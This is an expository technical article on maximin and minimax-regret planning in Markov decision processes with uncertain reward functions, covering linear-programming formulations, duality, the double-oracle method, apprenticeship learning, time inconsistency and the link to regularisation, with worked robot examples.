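# Maximin and minimax-regret planning over sets of reward functions

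## The planning problem when the reward function is known only up to a set

Maximin and minimax-regret planning are methods for choosing a course of action when the planner is unsure which goals are right. In ordinary planning, the planner has a model of what its actions lead to and a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and it looks for the behaviour that earns the highest total. Here the planner has a set of reward functions, any of which might be the right one. Maximin selects the behaviour whose lowest total across the set is highest. Minimax regret compares each behaviour's total with the best total available under the same reward function, and selects the behaviour whose largest shortfall is smallest. Other methods put probabilities on the reward functions and plan for the average, or for a more cautious summary of the possible outcomes.

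The reward set contains every reward function, or candidate reward, that is consistent with the planner's information. The planner has to commit to one policy before it learns which candidate is right.

### Markov decision processes and occupancy frequencies

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines an MDP by a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a starting distribution p₀ over states, transition probabilities P(s, a, s′) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward r(s, a). "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A reward that also depends on the next state can be replaced by its average over next states.

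A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may depend on the whole history or only the current state, and it may be randomised. A policy's value is the expected sum of its discounted rewards, where the reward at step t is multiplied by γᵗ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. Discounting makes later rewards count for less and keeps the total finite over an endless run.

As a function of the policy's action probabilities, value is awkward. It contains products of the probability of one choice and the probability of the next, and in general it is not concave, so the standard methods for maximising concave functions do not apply. A change of variables removes the difficulty. The occupancy frequency f(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s:

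f(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ · Pr(state s and action a at step t)

Multiply each frequency by the matching reward, add up, and the result is the policy's value. With r and f as vectors that have one entry per state-action pair,

value = r·f

In one of Grand-Clément's small examples, a process starts in a state s₀, moves to a good state G or a bad state B, then returns to s₀ and repeats. Only G gives a reward, which is 1 per visit. With γ = 0.9 and a policy that reaches G with probability 0.8 each time, the discounted visit frequencies are about 5.26 for s₀, 3.79 for G and 0.95 for B, so the value is 3.79. If the reward at G turns out to be 3, we can calculate the new value, 11.37, without simulating the process again. The frequencies capture everything about the policy and the dynamics that affects the value, and the rewards only weight them. Planning over many candidate rewards relies on this separation.

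Not every list of non-negative numbers is a possible f. The discounted time spent in a state must equal the time that flows into it, either from the start or from other states:

Σₐ f(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ P(s, a, s′) f(s, a), for every state s′

Grand-Clément shows that these equations, together with f ≥ 0, describe exactly the set F of achievable frequencies. F is a polytope, a flat-sided region in many dimensions. Adding up the equations shows that the entries of any f in F sum to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the example above. A policy that produces f takes action a in state s with probability f(s, a) divided by the sum of f(s, b) over all actions b. In a state with zero frequency, the policy can take any action because the process never reaches that state.

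Planning for a single reward function is therefore a linear program, that is, the maximisation of a linear function under linear constraints:

maximise r·f subject to f ∈ F

A problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 variables and 10 flow equations, which a modern solver handles easily. A linear function over a polytope is highest at some corner, and the corners of F correspond to policies that choose one fixed action in each state. So for one known reward there is always an optimal policy that never randomises, but for a set of rewards there may not be one.

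All of this assumes that the planner knows the transition probabilities. Much of the literature on robust planning studies the opposite case, where the reward is known and the transition probabilities are uncertain. Grand-Clément points out that occupancy frequencies stop being useful in that case, because F itself changes with the transition probabilities. When only the reward is uncertain, F is fixed, and each candidate reward is a linear objective over it.

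### Where reward sets come from

A planner may have only a set of possible reward functions because a reward function expresses what somebody wants, which, outside special cases, can't be observed directly. Transition probabilities, by contrast, can be estimated from data. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, which first appeared in 2009, Regan and Boutilier (2012) give three reasons why it is difficult to get the function by asking for it outright. People find it very hard to turn preferences into exact numbers, and they would have to supply a number for every state and action. They also tend to confuse the immediate reward of a state with its long-run value. For example, a corridor may seem good only because it leads somewhere good.

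People can supply partial information about the reward function. A domain expert may be confident that an hour's delay reduces the reward by between 3 and 8 units without being able to say where in that range. A program can also question the user. Regan and Boutilier use bound queries of the form "is r(s, a) at least b?", which one can recast as a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. If b is the midpoint of the current interval for r(s, a), either answer halves the interval. Users can also compare policies. If a user prefers a policy with frequencies f₁ to one with frequencies f₂, then r·f₁ ≥ r·f₂, which jointly constrains the rewards of every state on which the two policies differ.

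Observed behaviour can also narrow the set of reward functions. If a demonstrator with frequencies h acts optimally, then r·h ≥ r·g for every achievable g, and each inequality rules out some reward functions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, starts from this idea. The inequalities never suffice alone, because a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, and so does any positive multiple of a reward that satisfies them. The planner therefore needs bounds from elsewhere to fix a scale.

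The remaining source is a proxy reward, a function that a designer wrote or trained and that may differ from the true reward. A planner can treat the proxy as evidence about what the designer wanted. This evidence is strong in the situations the designer had in mind and weak elsewhere. The section on inverse reward design explains how to turn it into a probability distribution.

### The forms a reward set takes

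The simplest set of reward functions is a finite list. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (Lutz, Vos and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of complete MDPs that share states, actions and discount factor but may differ in dynamics, rewards and starting distribution. A list of candidate rewards is the special case where only the rewards differ. Lists often come from sampling. *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) requires only that the samples cover the possible models adequately, because a worst-case rule does not use how often each one occurs. However, the planner has no protection against a reward that is missing from the list.

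A box set gives each state-action reward its own interval, and the rewards vary independently within their intervals. Expert bounds and bound queries produce sets like this. The random test problems that Regan and Boutilier used to compare query strategies had 10 states and 5 actions, which gives 50 intervals and a box with 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵. A policy's value can vary over a range whose width is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the policy's visit frequency times the width of the reward interval. Intervals on states the policy never visits therefore don't add to the uncertainty about its value.

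Treating the rewards in different states as independent is often a bad description of what the planner knows. Suppose forty squares of a robot's map are a kind of ground it has never crossed. A box set includes rewards under which one square is harmful and the identical square next to it is valuable, and it includes the reward under which every uncertain state has its lowest possible value. A coupled set, in which rewards in different states vary together, can exclude such combinations.

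The general way to write a coupled set is as a polytope, Cr ≤ d, where each row of the matrix C and the matching entry of the vector d give one linear constraint. A box is the special case in which every row involves a single reward. Comparison answers give rows that involve many, and Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, warn that the shortcuts available for independent intervals then no longer work. Rows can also come from background knowledge. When Regan and Boutilier modelled the allocation of computing resources among servers, they assumed that a server's utility never falls when it receives more resources, which is a linear inequality between two unknown rewards. Authors generally assume that the polytope is bounded, because otherwise the worst case may be minus infinity for every policy,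 which leaves no way to rank them.

Linear feature weights couple rewards more compactly. The reward is a weighted sum of known features of the state and action, r(s, a) = w₁φ₁(s, a) + w₂φ₂(s, a) + …, and only the weights w are uncertain. All forty squares of unknown ground then share one weight, so they are good or bad together. This can greatly reduce the number of unknowns. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, tested problems with up to 64 states, described by six yes-or-no variables, whose reward was a sum of contributions from only two of the variables. In a product-configuration example from Boutilier and colleagues, four yes-or-no attributes give sixteen configurations, but the utility is a sum of one term for attributes A and B and another for B and C, so eight numbers determine it. The planner then knows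 only an interval for each of those numbers, such as 9 to 17 for one combination of A and B.

Finally, a planner may have a posterior, a probability distribution over candidate rewards given the evidence, usually stored as a few hundred or a few thousand samples. This is again a finite list, but the fraction of samples in a region now estimates that region's probability. The planner may use this information or ignore it and treat the samples only as a list of candidates.

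A policy has the same worst value and the same largest regret over a finite list of reward functions as over the polytope of all weighted averages of the list's members. For a fixed policy, the value r·f is linear in r, so it reaches its minimum over the polytope at a corner, and every corner is a member of the list. Regret is the largest of several linear functions of r minus another linear function, so it is convex in r and reaches its maximum at a corner too.

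### Three rules for choosing a policy

Write R for the reward set. If the planner has probabilities pᵢ for the candidates rᵢ, it can maximise expected value:

max over f ∈ F of Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ·f)

Maximin uses no probabilities and looks at each policy's worst candidate:

max over f ∈ F of [ min over r ∈ R of r·f ]

Minimax regret compares the policy, under each candidate, with the best policy g for that same candidate:

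min over f ∈ F of [ max over r ∈ R of ( max over g ∈ F of r·g − r·f ) ]

The expression in round brackets is the regret of f under r. A policy's witness reward is the candidate reward function under which the policy has its largest regret.

Because value is linear, the sum in the first formula, Σᵢ pᵢ (rᵢ·f), equals r̄·f, where r̄ = Σᵢ pᵢ rᵢ is the mean reward function. Planning for the expected value is therefore ordinary planning for the mean reward function, and it takes one linear program however many candidates there are. However, this method ignores the spread of the candidates, so it treats a state worth exactly 4 the same as a state worth either −996 or 1,004 with equal chances. Minimising average regret has the same limitation. The best achievable value under each candidate does not depend on the policy chosen, so minimising average regret selects the same policies as maximising average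 value. A rule that is sensitive to the spread must use some operation other than the average, and both worst-case rules take the extreme over R.

Boutilier and colleagues accept that averaging is appropriate when someone can supply the probabilities, but they object to it on mostly practical grounds. Good prior distributions over the preferences of a wide class of users are hard to construct and hard to compute with, whereas bounds are easier to obtain and maintain. They add that a recommendation that is near-optimal on average is little comfort to a user for whom it turns out badly, and that some procurement clients have wanted a guaranteed limit on how much money they could forgo. Minimax regret provides such a limit. If the smallest achievable maximum regret is δ, then whichever candidate reward is true, no other policy would have earned over δ more in expectation than the minimax-regret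 policy. This guarantee holds only if the true reward is in the set, and δ may be too large to be reassuring.

Both worst-case rules are in current use. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the maximin problem over a convex, compact set of rewards as a linear special case of a wider class of robust objectives. Lutz and colleagues define minimax regret as above, but with whole MDPs in place of rewards.

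### A robot with three routes

One example illustrates every rule. A robot can stay where it is, take a detour over familiar ground, or take a shortcut across a patch of a type of ground it has never encountered. All three options take the same amount of time, so discounting does not favour any of them. There are three candidate reward functions. The patch is harmful under A, neutral under B, and valuable under C. The scores are totals for the whole route.

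| Route | A: patch harmful | B: patch neutral | C: patch valuable | Mean, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Detour | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Shortcut | −10 | 5 | 18 | 4.33 |

Under candidate B the patch contributes nothing, so the shortcut's value of 5 comes from the rest of the route. Candidate A subtracts 15 from this value for the patch, and candidate C adds 13. The candidates form a feature-weight set in which only the patch's weight is uncertain.

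The example is an MDP that ends after one decision. The occupancy frequencies are the probabilities of the three routes, so F is a triangle with the routes at its corners. A coin toss between Detour and Shortcut is the vector (0, ½, ½). Its value is the dot product with the relevant column, which gives −4 under A, 3.5 under B and 10 under C.

A planner that maximises expected value with equal weights takes Shortcut. A maximin planner takes Detour. A minimax-regret planner randomises between the two, in proportions calculated in the section on that rule. None of these planners takes Stay, which scores less than Detour under every candidate. Regan and Boutilier call a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one candidate, which is true of Detour and Shortcut but not of Stay.

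The mean planner's choice does not change as the harm gets worse, provided the benefit grows by the same amount. If the Shortcut row were −1,000, 5 and 1,008, its mean would still be 4.33 and the planner would still cross the patch.

Randomising may look odd in a robot, and in some applications it is an obstacle. Grand-Clément asks how to explain to medical practitioners that part of a treatment decision comes from a random-number generator. Lutz and colleagues restrict their planner to deterministic policies, mainly to keep the search manageable, and acknowledge that randomised policies might do better on some problems. The restriction would matter for the robot, because its planner would have to pick one corner of the triangle.

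### Origins in statistics

The worst-case rules are older than MDP planning. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered a statistician who must choose a procedure knowing only that the distribution producing the data belongs to some class. A procedure's risk under a given distribution is the expected loss from a wrong decision plus the expected cost of the observations. Wald defined a Bayes solution as a procedure that minimises the average risk under a given prior over the distributions, and a minimax solution as one that minimises the greatest risk. Replacing procedures with policies, distributions with candidate rewards, and risk with negative value turns these into the expected-value rule and maximin, respectively.

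Wald defended the minimax solution only as a choice that seemed reasonable when no prior exists or the experimenter does not know it. Under fairly weak conditions, a minimax solution is also a Bayes solution for the prior least favourable to the decision maker. In the robot example, a planner certain of candidate A would take Detour, as the maximin planner does.

Savage (1951) introduced the concept of regret in *The Theory of Statistical Decision*, an article that began as a review of Wald's book. According to Giocoli (2011), in *From Wald to Savage*, Savage defined the loss of an act in a given state of the world as the most that any act could earn in that state minus what this act earns. He distinguished this loss from negative income, which he thought Wald had failed to do. Savage credited the minimax principle to Wald. He used the word "regret" only later, and half-heartedly, in his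 1954 book.

Savage thought the negative-income version, which is maximin, was unjustifiably pessimistic, and objected that in some cases no amount of observation would change what the decision maker does. Savage found a better argument for the regret version, which is that a group whose members hold different opinions might adopt it as a compromise because it minimizes the greatest violation of any member's opinion. This argument carries over fairly directly to a reward set whose candidates come from different people, if their scales are comparable. But Giocoli recounts that by 1961 Savage was calling the minimax theory of statistics an acknowledged failure. That verdict was about whether the theory could serve as a general foundation for statistics, which is a much larger claim than that it is useful to a planner with a set of rewards and no probabilities.

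The difference between loss and negative income can change which route the robot chooses. Adding 20 to all three scores under candidate A makes the column 20, 22 and 10. Under A the robot still prefers Detour to Stay and Stay to Shortcut, by the same margins. The regrets and the order of the means don't change either. But the worst score for Shortcut is now 5, against 2 for Detour, so the maximin planner switches to Shortcut. Neither comparing routes nor observing which route somebody takes can show whether the 20 should be added. A maximin planner therefore has to settle where zero lies under each candidate before it starts, and its choice of policy can depend on the answer.

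## Computing a maximin policy

Once every candidate reward has a fixed zero and unit, a planner can find a maximin policy with a linear program only somewhat larger than the one for a single known reward. For box sets, ordinary planning with one particular reward function is enough.

### A finite list of rewards

For a list r₁, …, r_K, add a variable t for the worst-case value and require that t not exceed the policy's value under any candidate:

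maximise t subject to t ≤ rᵢ·f for every i, and f ∈ F

At the optimum, t equals the lowest of the values rᵢ·f, and no other policy has a higher lowest value.

Suppose a robot faces two kinds of terrain, X and Y, and has two candidate reward functions. It can also stay put, which scores 0. Rewards are not discounted.

| Candidate | Cross X | Cross Y | Cross both |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 3 | −1 | 2 |
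| r₂ | −1 | 3 | 2 |

If the robot may cross only one terrain and crosses X with probability p, the constraints are t ≤ 4p − 1 and t ≤ 3 − 4p. The largest feasible t is 1, at p = ½. A fixed choice of terrain has a worst case of −1, so choosing by a fair coin flip improves the guarantee by 2. This guarantee applies to the expected score before the flip, and the robot may well score −1 afterwards.

Grand-Clément proves that for any compact reward set, some maximin policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current state. This holds because policies with memory achieve exactly the same set of occupancy frequencies as stationary policies, and these frequencies determine a policy's value under every candidate reward function.

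### Reward sets described by constraints

For a polytope Cr ≤ d, one constraint per corner is usually far too many. Linear-programming duality avoids listing the corners. With f fixed, finding the policy's worst candidate is itself a linear program:

minimise r·f subject to Cr ≤ d

Choose a non-negative multiplier for each row of C, collect the multipliers in a vector y, and suppose that C′y + f = 0, where C′ is the transpose of C. Then for every reward in the set,

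r·f = −y·(Cr) ≥ −d·y

The equality substitutes −C′y for f, and the inequality holds because y ≥ 0 and Cr ≤ d. Each such y therefore proves that the policy earns at least −d·y whichever candidate is true. When the reward set is non-empty and bounded, the duality theorem adds that the best of these lower bounds equals the minimum exactly. The planner can replace the inner minimisation with a maximisation over y and then choose f and y together:

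maximise −d·y

subject to

f ∈ F

C′y + f = 0

y ≥ 0

In the terrain example, the weighted averages of r₁ and r₂ are the rewards with r(X) + r(Y) = 2 and −1 ≤ r(X) ≤ 3. The path across both terrains has f = (1, 1). A multiplier of 1 on the constraint r(X) + r(Y) ≥ 2 gives a lower bound of 2, which equals the path's return under either candidate. Crossing X alone has f = (1, 0), and its best lower bound is −1, from a multiplier of 1 on r(X) ≥ −1.

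The second formulation is much smaller than the first. In a problem with 10 states, 5 actions and an interval for each reward, the first needs 2⁵⁰ constraints, one per corner, while the second has 150 variables and 60 equations. If the rewards are weighted sums of features and the constraints apply to the weights, the equation C′y + f = 0 becomes C′y + Φ′f = 0, where Φ is the matrix of feature values. This gives one equation per feature instead of one per state-action pair.

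Grand-Clément extends the method to sets described by finitely many convex constraints, where duality gives a convex program. The method works because value is linear in the reward, and it doesn't carry over to uncertain transition probabilities. Algorithms for uncertain transitions usually assume rectangularity, meaning that the uncertain quantities in each state vary independently of those in other states. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes that weakening this assumption makes the values less conservative but harder to compute. When only the rewards are uncertain, the planner can drop the assumption and still solve a linear program.

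### Box sets reduce to ordinary planning

Let l and u be the vectors of lower and upper bounds in a box set. The rows of C express r ≤ u and −r ≤ −l, so the multipliers split into a part y⁺ for the upper bounds and a part y⁻ for the lower ones. The equation C′y + f = 0 becomes y⁻ = f + y⁺, and the objective becomes

−u·y⁺ + l·y⁻ = l·f − (u − l)·y⁺

Since u ≥ l, the best choice is y⁺ = 0, which leaves l·f. Every policy therefore has the same worst candidate, the reward function with every reward at its lower bound, so maximin over a box set is ordinary planning with that reward function. Any standard MDP algorithm can solve it, and there is always a deterministic optimal policy.

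The upper bounds don't affect the maximin policy. A state worth somewhere between −1 and 1,000 counts the same as a state worth exactly −1. If a user answers "no" when asked whether a reward is at least 500, the answer lowers the reward's upper bound but gives the planner no reason to change its policy.

Replacing a coupled set with the smallest box that contains it can change the maximin policy when a loss in one place comes with a gain in another. In the terrain example, the box allows each terrain to score anything from −1 to 3, so the path across both has a worst case of −2. The planner therefore stays put and gives up a guaranteed reward of 2. The replacement is harmless when all the rewards reach their lowest values together. For example, if forty squares of unknown ground share one feature weight, the lowest corner of the box is already in the coupled set, and the maximin policy is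 the same.

### An adversary who chooses the reward

Maximin also describes a game in which the planner chooses a policy and an adversary chooses the reward to minimise the planner's value. If the adversary may randomise over the candidate rewards, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. When the adversary moves first, the planner knows the weights qᵢ and plans for the mean reward Σᵢ qᵢrᵢ. The maximin value is therefore the best value the planner can achieve under the weights that make that best value lowest. These weights are Wald's least favourable prior.

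Knowing those weights is not enough to find the maximin policy. In the terrain example they are ½ and ½, and the mean reward is 1 on each terrain. Always crossing X and tossing a coin to choose the terrain are both optimal for that mean reward, but only the coin toss guarantees an expected reward of 1 under either reward function.

*Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) considers a robot that must reach a goal while an opponent hides sensors along the way. Each placement of the sensors defines a vector of costs, and the robot minimises its highest expected cost, which is maximin with the signs reversed. The same method applies to problems without a real opponent. In one of the paper's examples, three judges assess a welding robot, one on speed, one on power consumption and one on precision, and any of them can eliminate it.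 The maximin policy maximises the lowest of the three scores.

The robot in the main example can't tell when a sensor is watching it, and this assumption can affect what a planner can guarantee. Grand-Clément considers a single state with two actions, where one always gives a reward of 1 and the other 0, but the planner doesn't know which. If it can't see its rewards, it can guarantee an average of ½ per step by tossing a coin, for a discounted total of 5 at γ = 0.9. If it sees the first reward, it knows which action to take from then on, and the guarantee rises to 9.5. But if the averages of the two reward functions are also candidates, both actions may give ½, so observation reveals nothing useful and the guarantee is 5 again. A list of reward functions and the polytope of its weighted averages can therefore give different guarantees when the planner sees its rewards, although they are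 interchangeable when it doesn't. McMahan and colleagues point out that planning for such observations turns the problem into a partially observable MDP, which is much harder to solve.

### The double-oracle method

The linear program for a finite list can become too large when the list is long. If an opponent places two sensors among 100 possible positions, there are 4,950 cost vectors, each with an entry for every state-action pair. The double-oracle method of McMahan and colleagues works with a short list of policies and a short list of candidates, and extends each only when needed. In terms of rewards, each round has three steps:

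1. Solve the small game in which the planner and the adversary may use only the policies and candidates listed so far. The solution is a mixture of policies and a mixture of candidates.
2. Find the best policy of all against that mixture of candidates. This is ordinary planning for one reward, and the policy's value is an upper bound on the maximin value.
3. Find the worst candidate of all for that mixture of policies. The mixture's value under it is a lower bound.

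The method adds the new policy and the new candidate to the lists and repeats until the bounds meet or are close enough. It must finish because there are finitely many deterministic policies and candidates to add.

The three-route robot example from the previous section takes few rounds. The lists start with only Shortcut and candidate C, under which the patch is valuable. The best route against C is Shortcut, which scores 18, and the worst candidate for Shortcut is A, under which it scores −10, so the maximin value lies between −10 and 18. Once A is on the list, the adversary chooses it. The best route against A is Detour, which scores 2, so the upper bound drops to 2. Once Detour is on the list, the planner chooses it. Detour scores 2 under every candidate, so the lower bound is also 2. Stay and candidate B never enter the lists.

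In the 2003 experiments, a grid of 135 by 113 cells with 92 possible sensor placements took 8,713 seconds by direct linear programming and 18.3 seconds by the double-oracle method, which needed 30 rounds. McMahan and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the linear-programming solver running short of memory. On a grid of 54 by 45 cells with 32 placements, the times were 56.8 and 1.9 seconds. The absolute times mean little today because the experiments ran on a 1 GHz Pentium III. The double-oracle method's advantage should still hold on newer hardware, since it comes mainly from using a shortest-path algorithm for step 2, which is much faster than general linear programming. Regan and Boutilier later used a variant of the method as their maximin baseline and found it significantly faster than computing minimax regret.

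### Apprenticeship learning as a game

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied the same game to learning from an expert whose reward function is unknown. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. The apprentice knows which direction is good for each feature but not how much each one matters. Write μ(f) for the vector of expected discounted feature totals under a policy f, and μ_E for the expert's totals. The apprentice solves

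max over f of min over w of [ w·μ(f) − w·μ_E ]

This is maximin applied to the improvement over the expert. The maximin value can be positive and is never negative, because for any fixed weights the best policy does at least as well as the expert. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's feature totals, so the apprentice performed about the same as the expert, even when the expert did badly.

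Syed and Schapire solve the game with a multiplicative-weights algorithm. It starts with equal weights on the features. In each round it plans for the current weighted reward and computes the resulting policy's feature totals. It then multiplies each feature's weight by a factor that is smaller the more the policy's total exceeds the expert's. Features on which the apprentice lags therefore gain relative weight in the next round. After the last round, the apprentice picks one policy uniformly at random from all the rounds and follows it throughout. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of features, k, so going from 10 features to 100 doubles it.

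Their 2007 test used a toy driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove as fast as possible and ignored collisions, with 1.1 collisions per second. The apprentice that learned from it drove equally fast but had only 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly, tried to hit other cars and often left the road. Its apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

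The improvement comes from knowing the signs of the features. An apprentice unsure whether a feature is good or bad can include both it and its negative. If it does this for every feature, the guaranteed improvement falls to zero and the apprentice imitates the expert. Setting μ_E to zero gives plain maximin with no expert.

### Replanning and commitment

The linear program chooses a policy for the whole run, with one reward function applying throughout. Many planning algorithms instead work backwards, choosing the best action in each state from the values of the states that can follow. A natural maximin version of these algorithms uses the worst reward at each state separately. For a coupled set, this solves a different problem because the adversary can switch reward functions at every step. In the terrain example, it picks r₂ while the robot crosses X and r₁ while it crosses Y, so the path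 across both terrains scores −2 and the planner keeps the robot where it is.

Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023) proved in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* that, on a coupled set, the backward recursion always returns the maximin value for the smallest set that contains the coupled set and lets each state's rewards vary independently. In a large state space, this set can be far bigger than the original. Regan and Boutilier describe maximin as suited to dynamic programming because it decomposes over decision stages, but they reject the same decomposition for minimax regret because it gives the adversary too much power. Their objection also applies to maximin on coupled sets.

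A planner that solves the linear program correctly can still lose its guarantee if it replans along the way. The robot sets out to cross X and then Y, for a guaranteed 2. After crossing X, it solves the problem again from where it stands, ignoring what it has already earned. Crossing Y has a worst case of −1 and stopping scores 0, so it stops. Its worst case over the whole run is now −1, lower than the 0 it would have scored by staying put. The maximin plan for a coupled set is thus inconsistent over time, because applying the same rule later, with no new evidence about the reward, leads the robot to abandon the plan. The guarantee of 2 also fails if somebody else stops the robot halfway.

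One remedy is to keep a running total of reward under each candidate. After the robot crosses X, the totals are 3 under r₁ and −1 under r₂. Stopping leaves a worst case of −1, while crossing Y brings both totals to 2, so the robot continues. But running totals don't help with chance events. If the robot may cross only one terrain, it tosses a coin to choose. When the coin selects X, both totals are still 0. Crossing X has a worst case of −1, whereas tossing again has an expected total of 1 under either candidate, so a robot that reconsiders after every toss keeps tossing and never crosses.

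Chance in the environment can have a similar effect. In an example from Grand-Clément, a process is equally likely to start in either of two states. One state offers a gamble that gives high reward under exactly those reward functions that give low reward in the other state. The maximin policy chosen before the start state is known takes the gamble half the time, as a hedge. If the planner replans after seeing that it started in the state with the gamble, it has nothing left to hedge and takes the safe action with certainty.

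Box sets cause none of these problems, because the lowest corner is the worst candidate from every state and at every time. For a coupled set, the planner must follow its original policy to keep the original guarantee.

### Sensitivity to the zero point

In the previous section, adding 20 to every route's score under candidate A moved the maximin choice from Detour to Shortcut. The change is gradual. Add a constant c to A's scores, and let p be the probability of Shortcut and 1 − p that of Detour. The values are:

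- 2 + c − 12p under A
- 2 + 3p under B
- 2 + 16p under C

If c is zero or less, A is the worst candidate for every p, so p = 0 is best. If c is between 0 and 15, the maximin policy makes the expected return equal under A and B, which gives p = c/15. If c is 15 or more, the robot always takes Shortcut. So one can make any mixture of the two routes the maximin policy by choosing where to put the zero under A.

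In a process that runs forever, adding a constant b to the reward at every step adds b/(1 − γ) to every policy's value. With γ = 0.9, a shift of 2 per step produces the 20. The unit also matters. If all scores under r₁ in the terrain example are ten times as large, the constraints become t ≤ 40p − 10 and t ≤ 3 − 4p, and the probability of crossing X falls from 0.5 to about 0.3. As Grand-Clément notes, rescaling a reward by a positive factor doesn't change which policies are optimal for it, so observed choices can't determine the unit, just as they can't determine the zero.

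Syed and Schapire's driving test shows how easily a zero point can be set by accident. They also ran the algorithm without an expert, and the car drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. The collision and off-road features were each worth ½ per step when the car avoided the problem and 0 otherwise, while speed was worth ½, ¾ or 1. Speed could therefore never score below either safety feature, so the worst case always came from a safety feature. Subtracting ½ from the speed feature, so that it runs from 0 to ½, lowers every policy's value by the same amount under any given weights. But safe driving at medium speed then has a worst case of ¼ per step, under the candidate reward that counts only speed. Driving on the road at top speed has a better worst case as long as the car spends less than half its time in contact with other cars.

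In the version with an expert, subtracting w·μ_E cancels any such constant. The section on inverse reward design further discusses reference points like this one.

### Reward uncertainty as a penalty on the policy

Many learning algorithms maximise value minus a penalty that depends on the policy, a practice called regularisation. *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) showed that this is equivalent to maximin for some reward sets. Suppose the true rewards in each state differ from a nominal reward r₀ by a vector δ of length at most α. If the policy's action probabilities in that state are π, its expected reward there changes by δ·π. The worst δ points directly away from π, so the worst change is −α‖π‖, where ‖π‖ is the length of π. The planner can therefore subtract α‖π‖ from the expected reward in each state and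 plan as usual, without computing the worst-case rewards.

The penalty favours randomising. With two actions, a fixed choice has length 1 and a fair coin flip has length 0.71. If the nominal rewards are 1 and 0.9 and α is 1, the worst case is 0 for always taking the better action and about 0.24 for flipping the coin.

Gadot and colleagues extended the result to coupled sets, in which a single limit α applies to the whole reward vector. Lowering the reward in one state therefore leaves the adversary less room to lower it in others. The worst-case value is r₀·f − α‖f‖, so the penalty depends on the occupancy frequencies and no longer on each state's action probabilities separately. In the table, f(s) is the total frequency of state s.

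| How rewards may differ from r₀ | Penalty | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| A separate limit for each state-action pair | Σ f(s, a) α(s, a) | Avoiding uncertain actions |
| A separate limit for each state | Σ f(s) α(s) ‖π(s)‖ | Mixing actions within a state |
| One limit for the whole reward vector | α‖f‖ | Spreading visits over states and actions |

With γ = 0.9, the frequencies add up to 10. Under the single limit, a policy that spends all its time on one state-action pair has a penalty of 10α, and one that divides its time evenly among four pairs has a penalty of 5α. The worst reward for a policy is lower than r₀ by αf(s, a)/‖f‖ at each pair, so the reduction is largest at the pairs the policy visits most often.

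The equivalence is weaker in the other direction, from penalties to reward sets. *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes* (Derman, Men and colleagues, 2023) derives the reward sets that correspond to common penalties, including entropy, which rewards randomness, and Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance from a reference policy. In this construction, the reward sets depend on the policy. Different policies are therefore judged against different sets of reward functions, so the result is not maximin over one fixed set.

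Using the penalty is faster than solving a minimisation problem at every step. In a 2023 test on a 5-by-5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman, Men and colleagues evaluated a fixed policy in 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds without it. For the single limit, Gadot and colleagues could evaluate a policy in a similar way but could not use value iteration to find the best one, because changing an action in one state changes the frequencies, and so the penalty, in other states. They instead used gradient ascent on the policy and proved that it converges to the maximin value.

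In 2023 they also compared the single limit with separate limits per state on a small problem. The test rewards came from a distribution in which rewards in different states were correlated, and the planner didn't know this distribution. Over the worst 5% of 1,000 draws, the policy planned with the single limit had the higher average value, and its results depended less on the choice of α. The correlated test rewards may have favoured the single limit. A ball is a crude description of what a planner knows, since it excludes rewards only for being too far from r₀. When the planner knows more specific constraints, such as r(X) + r(Y) = 2, the linear program can include them directly.

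## Computing a minimax-regret policy

Minimax regret compares each policy's value with the best value achievable under the same candidate reward, so the planner doesn't have to choose a zero point for each reward function. But it does have to compute the best achievable value under every candidate that could turn out to be the worst case. This adds little computation for a short list of candidates, but can take far too much for a reward set described by constraints.

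### A finite list of rewards

Suppose the planner knows the transition probabilities, may randomise, and has a list of candidates r₁, …, r_K. It first solves the ordinary planning problem for each candidate separately, which gives the best values V₁, …, V_K. It then solves one more linear program:

minimise δ subject to Vᵢ − rᵢ·f ≤ δ for every i, and f ∈ F

The Vᵢ are constants by this stage, so every constraint is linear in f. The last program is about as large as the maximin program for the same list.

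In the three-route robot example, the best score is 2 under reward function A (patch harmful), 5 under B (neutral) and 18 under C (valuable). A route's regret under each reward function is the best score minus that route's score.

| Route | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Detour | 0 | 3 | 16 | 16 |
| Shortcut | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

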